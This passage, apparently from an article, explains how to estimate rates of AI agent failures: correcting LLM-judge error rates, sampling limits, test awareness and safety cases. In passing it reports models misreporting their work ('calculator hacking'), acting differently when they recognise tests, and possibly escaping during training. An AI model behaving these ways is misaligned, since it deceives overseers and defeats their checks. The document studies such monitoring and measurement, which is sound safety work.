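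A simple text search can also find failures that judges and human labels miss. Wang and colleagues searched 58 runs of Magentic-One and found that 26 had ended when a model supplier's content filter stopped the orchestrator. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attributed most of these failures to a different agent.

Developers also use models to catch incidents as they happen. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring that includes probes of a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, followed by a human response. To estimate how many incidents occur, the company also needs to audit a random sample of traffic that raised no alarm, because the number of incidents that reach people leaves out any that the monitoring missed.

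### Correcting a measured rate

Suppose a judge flags 3% of the refund company's runs, and its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate 2%. The flagged runs include some good ones and leave out some bad ones. If p is the flagged share, s the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and θ ("theta") the true rate, then

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 1.3%.

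Among 10,000 runs, about 128 would be bad, and the judge would flag 103 of them along with 197 good ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which Rogan and Gladen introduced for medical screening in 1978.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
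| 3% | 0% |

If the 2% comes from a test in which the judge wrongly flagged ten of 500 good runs, the 95% interval for the false positive rate is 1.1% to 3.6%. The true rate of bad runs could then be anywhere from zero to 2.4%, even if the other two figures were exact. The correction removes a known bias, but a small validation set can leave the answer too uncertain to use. The interval can also widen sharply when s − f is small, meaning the judge flags bad runs only slightly more often than good ones (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

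As with guardrail alerts, false positives matter most when the behaviour is rare. For common behaviours, the correction may change the estimate little. For example, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for agents, adjusted its measured rate from 26.1% to 26.5%.

When a judge flags nothing, the true rate still has an upper limit as long as the judge's sensitivity is above zero. The flagged share p is at least sθ, where s is the sensitivity and θ is the true rate, so the true rate is at most p/s. If a judge flags none of 300 runs, p could be up to 1%. The true rate is then at most about 1.25% if the sensitivity is 80%, or 5% if it is 20%. Zhang and colleagues argue that no correction can recover the true rate when a judge flags nothing. That is right for their gate, which had no connection to the quality scores, but too strong as a general rule.

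The judge's error rates also have to apply to the runs in the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured its judge's error rates on comparisons involving AI-written reviews and assumed that they also held for comparisons between human reviewers, an assumption it calls "plausible but untested". A company that changes its agents may face the same problem, because a judge that was accurate on the old agents' transcripts may be less accurate on the new agents' transcripts.

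### When an estimate stops applying

An estimate describes the system that produced the sample and the people who were using it. A new model, a reworded instruction, a different tool, an extra agent or a new group of customers can change the rate. Suppose the refund company pays 1,500 refunds a week and edits the orchestrator's instructions every Monday. Even if it checked every refund and found no errors, it would never have the 2,995 refunds it needs for any one version. It could claim only that the version's error rate is below about one in 500, unless it assumed that its edits don't affect errors.

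Before releasing a new model, a developer can try to predict how often it will misbehave. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and measured how often it misbehaved. For types of misbehaviour whose rates later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts covered only the types that involve disallowed content. For those types, this method was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

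The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was not clearly better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and less to changes in what users asked.

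Those tests regenerated only one response at a time. In a multi-agent system, a different response could change every later handoff, and the recorded tool results might no longer fit. Williams and colleagues made progress on this problem for internal coding agents by using another model to simulate the tools. When the simulator had access to the code and to past tool results, a model trying to tell the real run from the simulated one was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. They haven't shown that this works for several agents that delegate to one another.

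Simulated users are another source of error. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) tested customer-service agents and found that customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations but only 22.4% of simulated ones. The simulated ranking of four versions of an agent placed the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. Simulation therefore seems more useful for choosing between versions than for estimating how often one will fail.

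Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Simulations based on real conversations looked much more like real use.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one had opposite effects. A company therefore can't correct a test result with a standard adjustment for test awareness, because it doesn't know in advance which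 way the error goes.

### Using estimates in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. The designer starts by deciding what belongs to the system and under which conditions the argument applies (Long, 2026, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*). For refunds, this means deciding whether the case covers requests from customers' own AI agents.

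The refund company might argue that wrong refunds will cost it no more than $50,000 a quarter on average. It expects 100,000 refunds a quarter, its sample supports an error rate below one in a thousand, and the payment software rejects any refund above $500. That means at most 100 wrong refunds on average, of up to $500 each. The argument depends on the $500 limit as well as the error rate, because without the limit one very large refund could cost more than all the others combined, and the sample would give almost no warning of it. The argument also needs a rule for when to take a new sample, such as after any change to an agent.

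AI companies have begun to use safety cases for much greater dangers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

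Sampling can support some of the claims in such a case. Once staff are using a model, its many ordinary runs make it possible to estimate how often it ignores an instruction or misreports its work. Sampling is much less useful for showing that a model won't escape during training. Twenty training runs without an escape would still be consistent with a 14% risk of escape per run, even assuming the next model is like the earlier ones. The 35-second limit needs other evidence, such as repeated stop drills. Even perfect drills wouldn't show that anyone would notice an escape in time to order a stop.

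Most samples are also too small to catch rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it, yet a product with 100 million conversations would have about ten such failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily, but acknowledge that this won't help if a new ability creates a danger that old conversations never bring out. Sampling also can't rule out that a model will behave well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests.

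In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover also predicts that dangerous models will be deployed with an auditor's approval because of pressure to continue. The limits of sampling support the argument about convincing cases, at least for rare or deliberate harm. The prediction about auditors depends more on their independence and powers than on statistics.

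Some of the missing evidence has to come from people who look for failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes adversarial auditing, which tries to provoke bad behaviour, alongside tests and monitoring. In November, the evaluator Transluce agreed to spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A failure that auditors provoke disproves a claim that it can't happen, but it doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.
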